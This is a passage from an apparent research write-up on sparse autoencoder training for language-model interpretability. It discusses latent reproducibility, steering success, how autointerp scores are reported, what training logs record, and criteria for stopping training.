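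The smaller set was better in some ways. The share of live latents that reappeared across three random starts rose from under 2% (at most about 330 latents) to about 35% (roughly 600). Steering with the described latents (adding a decoder direction to the language model's activations to influence its text) succeeded in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% before. The average autointerp score over described latents reflected neither the loss of latents nor these improvements. A simple remedy is to report the number and share of all latents that score above a fixed level, such as 0.8. Dead latents and those without a valid description then count as failures instead of being left out of the average.

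### What researchers log and when they stop

Published training logs mostly cover the first two rows of the table at the start of this section. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained an SAE with 22,528 latents on a model of fluid flow and logged the total loss, the reconstruction and auxiliary losses, the number of dead latents and the learning rate. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports normalised reconstruction error and explained variance for its SAEs on an image generator, and MacMillan and Ouellette plotted loss and the share of live latents. None of these logs includes a score for how well the latents can be described during training.

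SAE training usually stops after a fixed length. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained for five passes through their data, Brzozowski and Chung mostly for 50 million tokens, Korznikov and colleagues for 500 million, and Gerasimov and colleagues usually for a billion. A fixed length makes SAEs easy to compare, but it doesn't adapt to how fast a particular SAE learns.

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different token budgets, so their results give a rough retrospective test of stopping when reconstruction levels off. On Gemma-2-2B, stopping at 50 million tokens would have barely reduced loss recovered or autointerp scores, though most latents didn't yet closely match the longer-trained version. On Pythia-160M, autointerp was still rising at that point. Whether stopping early is harmless depends on the language model, and on whether the researcher needs good average scores or particular latents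 that further training would keep. Because these were separate runs, the comparison is only a guide to stopping a single run early.

A better rule would combine several measures. For example, training could continue until paired autointerp scores change by less than 0.01, the number of live latents holds steady, and most encoder and decoder directions stop drifting over a doubling of the tokens. Detecting a change of 0.01 four times out of five would take about 250 latents with 100 test passages each, and more if latents change by very different amounts. Once these conditions are met, the learning rate should be lowered before the run ends, since this can itself improve the SAE. The thresholds are guesses, which could be tested by continuing some runs well past the stopping point and scoring the same latents again.
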